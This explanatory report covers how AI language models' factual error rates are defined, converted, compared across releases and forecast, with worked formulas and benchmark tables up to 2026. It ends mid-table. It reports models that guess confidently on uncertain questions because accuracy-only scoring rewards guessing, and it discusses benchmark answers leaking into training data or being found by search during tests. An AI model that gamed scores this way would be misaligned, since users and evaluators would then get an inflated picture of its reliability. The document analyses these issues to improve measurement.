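# Forecasting the factual error rates of AI models and deciding how far to rely on them

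## What counts as a factual error, and how the rate is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft legal and medical text and write software. Some of what the models write is false, and it usually reads as smoothly as the rest. Such a falsehood is commonly called a "hallucination". Developers, academics and testing firms publish error rates, which change from release to release. An institution that wants to rely on a model has to work out how often it is wrong now, how that rate is likely to change, and how much checking its output needs. It first has to establish what each published figure counts, because figures with the same name often count different things.

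A factual error is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the source given for it does not support. Support from the source matters because models do not always answer from memory.

### Memory, documents and citations

A model gives a closed-book answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. It gives a grounded answer from documents that a user supplied or a search tool retrieved. A citation in either kind of answer adds the claims that the source exists, that the answer describes it correctly, and that it supports the statement it is cited for.

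A model can do badly on one kind of factual test and well on a very different one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives 40% wrong answers for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately hard factual questions, with no web access. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives an error rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 on a test by the company Vectara that was grounded, meaning the model worked from text it was given.

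Models still make errors when they are given documents to work from. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses from three tools that answered questions about a collection of documents, and 12 of them contained a hallucination. The rate was 13% for Google's NotebookLM and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the samples were small, so the gap is rough. In one case, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. Such a claim is an error against the document whether or not it is true. An answer can also repeat its document faithfully and still be false because the document is wrong.

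A citation can be wrong even when the claim it accompanies is correct. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers with the errors marked, has a separate category for answers that attribute a claim to the wrong verse, book or source. An answer can also cite a real source and describe it accurately, but use it for a statement it does not support.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses an older pair of terms that can be confusing. It calls hallucinations "closed domain" if they concern a supplied text and "open domain" if they concern the world at large, so "closed domain" is close to the opposite of "closed-book". GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones, so the two abilities improved by different amounts even within a single release.

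### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain by declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) count an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Any contradiction makes the answer incorrect, even a hedged one. For example, if a model is asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and it names Wout Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too, its answer is incorrect. An answer that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it counts as "not attempted".

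Tests differ on that last rule, so the same answer can be graded in three ways. One SimpleQA question asks for the exact date on which an album was certified gold, which is October 23, 2018. If a model replies "October 2018", the original SimpleQA rules count the question as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has a fourth class, "partially correct", for accurate answers that lack the required detail. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving supplied text into a model's permanent memory, uses a SimpleQA grading prompt that counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Some of the questions are also flawed. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) puts the share at about 3%, so a model that gets 2 or 3% of that test wrong might not be making any real errors.

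In the formulas below, N is the number of questions, c the number the model answers correctly, w the number it answers wrongly, and a the number on which it abstains. The table shows shares for two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the first three rows, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
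|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | w / N | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 1% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate | w / (N − c) | 99% | 33% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | w / (c + w) | 76% | 54% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | −51 | −4 |

Someone choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini. For every thousand questions like these, it would give 20 more right answers than the newer model, but also 490 more wrong ones. o4-mini, the older model, almost never abstains, and a test that scores only accuracy doesn't reward abstaining.

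The hallucination rate in the table follows the definition of Jackson and colleagues. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, among those it did not answer correctly. The rest are questions where it abstained (or gave a partial answer, where the test allows for that). Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the chance that an answer is wrong. Other sources use the same phrase for other quantities. OpenAI uses it in its SimpleQA table for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and elsewhere in the same document for the percentage of claims that contain an error. *FactNet* (2026), a paper on a very large multilingual database of facts, divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse. On a single run of a single test, gpt-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate is 26% by the definition in OpenAI's SimpleQA table, 33% by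 that of Jackson and colleagues, and 54% by that of *FactNet*.

### Moving between the rates

Accuracy and the hallucination rate together fix the wrong-answer share:

wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor is the share of questions the model does not answer correctly, and the second is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly. Their product is 0.76 × 0.987 = 0.75 for o4-mini and 0.78 × 0.333 = 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The identity still holds when a test grades some answers as partially correct, because the denominator of the hallucination rate includes them.

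The hallucination rate can also be calculated from a model's accuracy and net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, the best on both measures. The difference between them, 12%, is the wrong-answer share. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. A model with a much lower hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers if its accuracy is low. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, but its accuracy was only 16%, so its wrong-answer share was 0.84 × 0.26, or about 22%, nearly double that of Fable 5.2. The newer edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which if anything counts against Fable in this comparison.

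The net score has a quirk of its own: a model that never answers scores 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. It also treats one wrong answer as exactly as bad as one right answer is good. For many uses that is too lenient. Wei and colleagues describe the general version, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty k. A model whose chance of being right is q gains on average from answering when

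q − k(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, which gives the net score, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. With k = 9, confidence must be above 90%, and the two small OpenAI models would score −651 and −212 per hundred questions.

A rule like that is useful only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is what calibration measures. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues tested calibration by asking models to state a confidence with each answer, and by asking the same question 100 times to see how often the most common answer came back. The 2024 models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. The frequency of the answer was a better guide. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the two roughly matched. Calibration is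 different from knowledge. OpenAI points out that a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to estimate how far its knowledge goes.

### From claims to whole responses

A SimpleQA answer contains one fact, but a memo or a biography contains dozens, so its error rate can be calculated per claim or per response. The rate per claim is the share of claims that are wrong, after the text has been split (usually by another model) into single checkable statements. The rate per response is the share of responses that contain at least one error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained an error when the model could search. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives an error rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and tax. The two results are compatible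 because the first rate is per response and the second is per claim.

Suppose each claim is wrong with probability p, and an error in one claim makes an error in another no more or less likely. Then all n claims in a response are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* puts p at 0.8% for GPT-5 in thinking mode on a set of prompts asking for detailed descriptions of people, places and things. At that rate, a response of 10 claims contains at least one error about 8% of the time, one of 50 claims 33% of the time, and one of 100 claims 55% of the time. Fifty claims is not a lot, since a typical biography by GPT-4o contains about 60 facts, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). To keep 19 in 20 responses of 50 claims free of errors, the rate per claim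 would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Errors are rarely exactly independent, so the formula can be off. If every response has n claims, the average number of errors per response is np however the errors are distributed, here 0.4. The share of responses with an error must then lie between p and np. It would be 0.8% if every response with an error had all its claims wrong, and 40% if no response had more than one error. The formula's 33% is near the top of that range, so if it is badly wrong, it is probably too high because the errors are concentrated in fewer responses.

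Errors do cluster within answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. In the worst case, a small Llama model answering questions on a French-language civil code, 17.9% of claims lacked support and the average answer made 6.1 claims. The formula predicts errors in about 70% of answers, but the actual figure was 45.8%, and 44 of the 77 affected answers had more than one error. For GPT-4 on European data protection law, the formula was much closer, predicting about 33% against an actual 30.9%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) also reports that a few of the biographies it tested contained many unsupported claims.

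One possible cause is that one error leads to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes models that commit to a wrong answer and then invent facts to justify it. When GPT-4 was shown those invented facts on their own, it recognised 87% of them as false. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in step-by-step reasoning, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The effect seems weak in ordinary factual prose. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between one fact and the next, and no detectable correlation between facts further apart. When they planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, the accuracy of the later sentences did not drop. However, their correlation compares facts within a single biography, so it cannot detect a simpler possible cause, that some subjects are harder than others.

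Longer answers, by contrast, tend to have a higher error rate per claim. In GPT-4o's biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. Using a value of p measured on short answers in the formula for long ones will therefore give too low a figure.

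Before converting anything, it is worth checking that both rates count the same errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, shows 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong and 4.8% of its responses as affected, at roughly seven and a half claims per response. The formula would give about 29%. Bunching may explain some of the gap, but the rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per response only major ones, so the chart cannot show how much. The choice between "unsupported" and "contradicted" matters just as much. For one GPT-5 system in the study by Das and colleagues, 36.2% of answers contained a claim of either sort, and 5.3% contained one that the evidence contradicted. (For some of their other systems the stricter rate comes out higher than the looser one, which their definitions should rule out, so the strict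 figures need some caution.)

Refusals can reverse a model's ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named nonexistent software packages when asked for code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

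## Making results from different releases comparable

Companies usually publish a new model's error rate next to that of the model it replaces, so anyone who wants a longer trend has to combine figures from several documents. Two figures can go on the same trend line only if their tests used the same questions, the same grader, the same access to search, the same reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers) and the same version of the model. The questions and the grader matter most, because a change in either can make a comparison useless even if everything else matches.

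### Questions and graders

Most net scores on Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test fell in October 2026 when the company dropped the questions that had become too easy, although the models were the same. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,800 wrongly, and abstains on 600. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 30. If the tester then drops 1,000 questions that the model got right, accuracy falls to 52% and the net score to 16. The hallucination rate stays at 75%, because it is the share of wrong answers among the 2,400 questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it is the safest of the three measures to compare across this kind of revision.

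A new scoring method can change a test's results even when the questions stay the same. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a model's replies earn points against criteria written by doctors. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Thinking on the hard version of the test, by 42.0 to 40.5. OpenAI later updated its implementation of the test and recomputed the older scores. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2 trails GPT-5.1 by 38.9 to 41.4. The same card introduces a correction for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. With that correction, GPT-5.2 leads again, by 34.3 to 25.4. HealthBench covers more than factual accuracy, but any test graded by a model can be revised in similar ways.

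### Search, effort and version

Browsing lowers error rates and may also change which model looks better. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing Mashable, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and says GPT-5.2's rate drops when it can browse. In an article on the GPT-5.2 system card, Lyubimova reports the share of responses with at least one major error as 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% for the same three models. Her figures probably come from tests with browsing on, because she also gives GPT-5.2 an error rate of 0.8% per claim, and OpenAI reports rates below 1% for it with browsing. If so, GPT-5.1 had a lower error rate than GPT-5 without browsing but a higher one with it.

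Companies often mention reasoning effort only in a note, so it is easy to miss. OpenAI set it to the maximum for the factual results in its GPT-5.2 announcement. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest settings it deploys, because these account for most use, and capability tests at the highest (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The setting can affect the size of a reported gain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's improvement in factual accuracy over GPT-5.6 Sol is most pronounced at very low settings, so a comparison at high effort would show less progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results as a curve across effort levels, so readers can compare models at several settings.

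A model can also change while keeping its name. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, GPT-4o answered less than 40% of the questions correctly. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 44% for GPT-4o on the same test. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, so the score probably rose because GPT-4o had been updated. In August 2026 two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once, a July version in the coding tool Codex and an August version in ChatGPT. Anyone keeping a record of error rates should therefore note the tested version's ship date along with the model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) gives this date as February 26, 2026.

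Some scores vary a lot when OpenAI restates them in a later card, though the company warns only that they "may vary slightly". On a test of simulated conversations about mental health, GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 in the April 2026 card and 0.820 in the July one, so the share of its replies that broke the company's policy rose from about 2% to 18%. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical in the two cards. Either the test stayed the same and GPT-5.5 changed, or OpenAI copied the older scores across without running those models again. The change in GPT-5.5's score shows how far a published score can move within three months, although this test did not measure factual accuracy.

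### The restated GPT-5 figure

The reported factual error rates for GPT-5 Thinking also changed between releases. According to Lyubimova, OpenAI reported error rates of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for the model in August 2025, then 1.1% and 7.3% in the GPT-5.2 card that December.

| Model | Wrong claims, August card | Wrong claims, December card | Responses with a major error, August card | Responses with a major error, December card |
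|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 1.5% | – | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 0.8% | – | 5.8% |

Comparing the August figure for GPT-5 with the December figure for GPT-5.2 suggests that errors per claim fell by 82%, but the fall within the December card is 27%. The error rate per response rises by 21% in the first comparison and falls by 21% in the second.

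The two rates for GPT-5 moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by a single change. A better version of the model or easier prompts would normally lower both, and a stricter grader would raise both. The count of wrong claims may have become narrower. In August it included minor as well as major errors, while in December OpenAI mentioned only claims with "a factual error". At about seven and a half claims per response, the August rate equals 0.34 wrong claims per response, and most of those must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses, since only 4.8% of responses had a major error. If responses were about as long in December, there were only 0.08 wrong claims per response, and nearly all of them would have to be major to affect 7.3% of responses. That is consistent with a count that left out minor errors. A grader that split each response into many more small claims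 would also lower the rate per claim. Neither change explains why the share of responses with a major error rose, so the prompts, the model version or the threshold for a major error probably changed as well. OpenAI does not mention the August figures in the card's discussion of hallucinations, and the cause remains uncertain.

### Tests built from earlier models' failures

Some tests favour newer models because of how their makers chose the questions. For SimpleQA, OpenAI hired people to write questions with a single, undisputed answer that would not change over time. Most of the questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly, so GPT-4o's score is worse than it would be on equally obscure questions chosen without regard to its answers. The questions were not selected using later models' errors, so part of those models' lead over GPT-4o comes from the selection.

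The problem is worse for prompts that users flagged. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, then runs new and old models on those prompts. *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls the model OpenAI's most factual yet, citing a comparison on such prompts in which GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's.

To see how this can mislead, take two models that each err on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. Out of 100,000 prompts, the old model fails on 5,000. If the tester keeps only those, the new model fails on 5% of them, or 250. The old model has 5,000 errors on this test and the new one 250, so the new one looks 95% better, yet on the full set of prompts each makes 5,000 errors. In general, if the new model fails on a share r of the prompts where the old one failed, then

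apparent improvement = 1 − r

Real models fail on many of the same prompts, so r is well above 5%. But even at r = 60%, a model that is no better overall would seem to make 40% fewer errors.

Running the old model again on the flagged prompts reduces the bias, because it will get some of them right the second time, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the old model has a weak spot covering 10% of prompts, where it errs half the time, and errs nowhere else. Its overall error rate is 5%, but all its flagged errors come from the weak spot, so it fails again on 50% of the flagged prompts. A new model with an equally large weak spot in unrelated places fails on only 5% of them, so it looks 90% better despite having the same overall error rate. If the two weak spots coincide, both models fail on 50% and the test is fair. Testing on flagged prompts also leaves out errors that users didn't notice and any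 new errors on prompts that the old model handled well.

In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on flagged prompts to be much higher than in ordinary use, and it warns against reading them as production rates. This warning does not address the bias in comparing an old model with a new one. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes that bias clearly for a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It says older models' lower scores on that test are "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

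Two of OpenAI's results help show how much selection matters. In July 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged prompts, but was significantly less likely to repeat the specific errors users had reported. Selection alone could produce that pattern, since a new model can avoid its predecessor's mistakes while making others. The August update gives better evidence of real progress. OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged prompts, on a set representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. If selection had caused most of the gain, the gain should have been larger on the flagged prompts.

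A fairer design samples prompts without looking at how either model performed on them. OpenAI does this when it forecasts how often a new model will break its content rules. It draws past conversations at random, has both models write a new final reply, and compares the results. It also checks the method by comparing the old model's simulated violation rate with its real one. For GPT-5.6, the typical gap was a factor of 1.2 in tests for disallowed content. The same approach would work for factual errors, though rare errors would require many more conversations than a test made up of known failures.

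### Faulty and leaked questions

OpenAI checked SimpleQA's answers in two stages. A second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which they agreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 and disagreed with the agreed answer on 5.6%. Half of these disagreements came from mistakes by the third person or the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from real defects, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted each other. The usual figure of 3% comes from this result, but with a sample of this size, the true share of defective questions could be about 2% to 4%.

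In 2025 researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a repaired version of SimpleQA with 1,000 of its questions. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the mix of topics, reconciled answers where sources disagreed, and rewrote the grader's instructions. Because both the questions and the grader changed, scores on the two versions should not be plotted on the same line.

Published questions can also end up in training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and would otherwise have accuracy A, its measured accuracy is A + m(1 − A). With A at 55% and m at 5%, the score rises to about 57%, which could be mistaken for a small improvement between releases. Comparing scores on public and private questions can help detect this. When Artificial Analysis launched Omniscience v1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two groups. The correlation was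 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, which would have made them higher. An average over 86 models could still hide memorisation by one of them, and the public questions may leak into the training data of later models.

A model that can search the web may also find the test's answers online while taking the test. For a test on laboratory procedures, OpenAI blocked a list of websites and used another model to look for suspicious browsing. A factual test that allows search needs similar precautions, especially if its answers are public.

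### When the grader is wrong

The large factual tests rely on a model to grade the answers, and that model makes mistakes too. For the August 2025 figures, OpenAI used a grader with web access and asked people to judge the same claims independently. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right, catching errors that the people had missed. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. In a different test in the same card, the model o3 graded all the answers, including its own, so it could have repeated its own mistakes when grading, which would make its error rate look too low.

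The effect of grading errors grows as models improve. Let p be the true share of false claims, d the grader's detection rate (the share of false claims it catches) and f the share of true claims that it wrongly marks as false. Then

measured rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims (d) and wrongly flags 1% of true ones (f). If 1% of claims are false, the measured error rate is 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged claims are actually true. If a new model halves the true error rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 1.4%, a drop of about 24%. Revising the grader to reduce f to 0.5% would lower the measured rate by about half a percentage point even if the model stayed the same, which is more than the 0.3-point gap reported between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the December card.

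If d and f are known, the true rate can be recovered:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

To estimate a grader's error rates, people have to check random samples of both the claims it passed and the claims it marked wrong. Checking only the claims marked wrong gives no information about the errors the grader missed.

### Linking two versions of a test

Sometimes the old and new tests really are different and the old results are still worth keeping. The usual solution is an anchor model, an older model that the tester runs again on the new test so that old and new scores can be linked. GPT-5 Thinking can serve as one for the two OpenAI cards, since it appears in both. It is better to link odds, p / (1 − p), than the rates themselves, because the result then always lies between 0% and 100%. The steps are:

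1. Convert the anchor's old and new rates to odds.
2. Divide the new odds by the old odds to get a conversion factor K.
3. Multiply another model's old odds by K, and convert the result back to a rate with odds / (1 + odds).

For GPT-5 Thinking, K is 0.24 for claims and 1.56 for responses. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong and 22.0% of its responses had a major error. On the December scale, these rates become about 3.3% and 31%. Both estimates are rough, because a single anchor isn't enough to tell whether K would be the same for a weaker model or whether GPT-5 itself had changed between the cards.

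Several anchors make that check possible. Suppose three models have wrong-answer shares of 10%, 20% and 40% on an old test and 15%, 28% and 50% on its replacement. The conversion factors are 1.59, 1.56 and 1.50, close enough to average, with a geometric mean of 1.55. A new model that gets 12% wrong on the new test would then have scored about 8.1% on the old one. Leaving out one anchor and predicting its old-test result from the others tests the link. Predicting the third model's result from the first two gives 38.9%, against an actual 40%. If the predictions miss by much more than this, the tests probably measure different things, and the trend should restart with the new test.

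The anchors should cover the range of scores that needs converting, and each must be the same dated version on both tests. When a revision only removes questions, as Omniscience v1.1 did, the tester can get a better comparison by rescoring the old answers on the remaining questions. Outsiders can make their own link from Artificial Analysis's chart of models' net scores on both versions. Net scores can be negative, so they can't be converted to odds, and it is easier to link accuracy and the wrong-answer share separately.

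### Allowing for chance

Even with identical tests, two rates can differ by luck. For a measured rate p on n questions, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, p is 5%, the margin is about 1.4 points, and the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points. The formula becomes unreliable for rates close to zero, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is a better choice. For 10 errors in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. A model with no errors in 1,000 questions could still have a true rate of about 0.3%.

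The formula assumes that questions are independent, but claims from the same response are not. If each response has m claims and the correlation between errors within a response is ρ, then n claims are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 claims per response and a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 claims count as about 290, and the margin of error around a 5% error rate grows from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Published intervals can also be too narrow. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.2 card that its intervals for some capability tests reflect variation between repeated attempts at the same problems but leave out some of the variation between problems.

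If two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions and have error rates of 5% and 4%, the margin of error on the difference is 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Each model would need about 3,300 questions for a one-point gap to exceed the margin. Testing both on the same questions helps, because a question that both get wrong is no evidence of which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* applies an exact paired McNemar test to its safety scores, which uses only the prompts on which two models' results differ. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one 40, with 35 errors in common. Then only the old model is wrong on 15 questions, and only the new one on 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. With only 20 errors in common, the split is 30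 to 20, and one at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time. The published error rates would be 5% and 4% in both cases, so a tester needs to keep the results for each question as well as the totals.

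## Answers from memory: accuracy and abstention since 2024

A model's closed-book score depends on how many facts it can recall and how readily it answers when it is unsure. The best models can recall far more facts than the best models of 2024. Their readiness to guess has risen and fallen, sometimes sharply between releases, which explains many of the surprising changes in published error rates.

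### SimpleQA and PersonQA

The GPT-5 system card gives SimpleQA results without web access for new and older OpenAI models. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
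| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5 answered only one more question in a hundred correctly than o3, but it gave six fewer wrong answers per hundred, mostly because it declined about 5% of the questions and o3 declined almost none. The two small models differ in the same way, but by much more.

PersonQA, another OpenAI test, measures how accurately models answer questions about public figures. It became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini showed that both models made more errors than o1, an earlier reasoning model.

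| Model | Released | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% |

o3 had twice o1's error rate, yet it also got 12 more questions in a hundred right. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more incorrect ones. The figures fit this. If the error rate is a share of all questions, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o1 left 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer and o3 only 8%. o4-mini is a smaller model that knows less, and it still answered most of the questions.

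### How AA-Omniscience works

SimpleQA and PersonQA come from a company testing its own models, while AA-Omniscience gives a longer record covering many companies. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or revised any that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one document. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8), and a reply of "25" counts as partially correct.

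The models get no documents or tools. Their instructions tell them to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The instructions don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that answers when it is 55% confident is not clearly disobeying them. Another model grades the replies.

At the launch in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Both lost most of that credit through wrong answers, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

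The overall ranking did not hold in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The test also has limits: its questions are all in English, many of its sources are American or British, and GPT-5 helped write the questions, which may favour related models.

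### Twenty months of releases on one test

Jackson and colleagues also publish a leaderboard, and its March 2026 edition covers models going back to 2024. The wrong-answer shares below are calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rates. The GPT-5.5 row comes from the April 24, 2026 edition. Where a model has several reasoning settings, the row shows the highest setting listed.

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
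|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 52% | 42% | 6% |
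| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 40% | 28% | 32% |

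The change from o1 to o3 on this test looks similar to the change on PersonQA. o3 gave slightly more right answers and many more wrong ones, and it abstained less than half as often. Since the two tests use different questions, the 2025 rise in errors was probably a real change in the models' behaviour.

Over the whole period, the accuracy of OpenAI's models more than doubled, but their share of wrong answers shows no clear trend. That share was 45% for both the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and ranged from 30% to 54% in between. A forecast for GPT-5.2 based on the fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have been far too low.

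Accuracy and abstention are not independent, although the table mostly supports the view that accuracy rises steadily while abstention depends on choices made in training. Across the table's 13 steps from one model to its successor, accuracy rose in nine and fell in four, and abstention rose in all four steps where accuracy fell. A model that declines uncertain questions loses credit for guesses that would have been right, so its accuracy can fall even if its knowledge is unchanged. Accuracy therefore slightly understates the knowledge of cautious models.

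The better a model picks which questions to decline, the less accuracy it loses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and less than one fewer right answer. GPT-5.1 gave 17 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 and three fewer right ones. The November version of GPT-4o gave 15 fewer wrong answers than an earlier version and four fewer right ones. The later model in each pair may also have known more or less, so these differences don't only reflect how well it chose what to decline. The Gemini result is the most encouraging because it suggests that a developer can remove nearly half of a model's errors with almost no loss of correct answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini's hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, while the March leaderboard shows a fall of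 41.

Abstention also changes with the reasoning setting. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38% of questions right and 38% wrong. At its highest setting, it got 44% right and 45% wrong. With the extra effort, it answered about 13 more questions per hundred and got slightly more than half of them wrong. Paying for more reasoning might therefore bring more errors as well as more correct answers.

### The leaders through 2026

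Successive editions of the leaderboard show how quickly the best scores have risen.

| Date | Version | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Wrong-answer share of the model with the highest net score |
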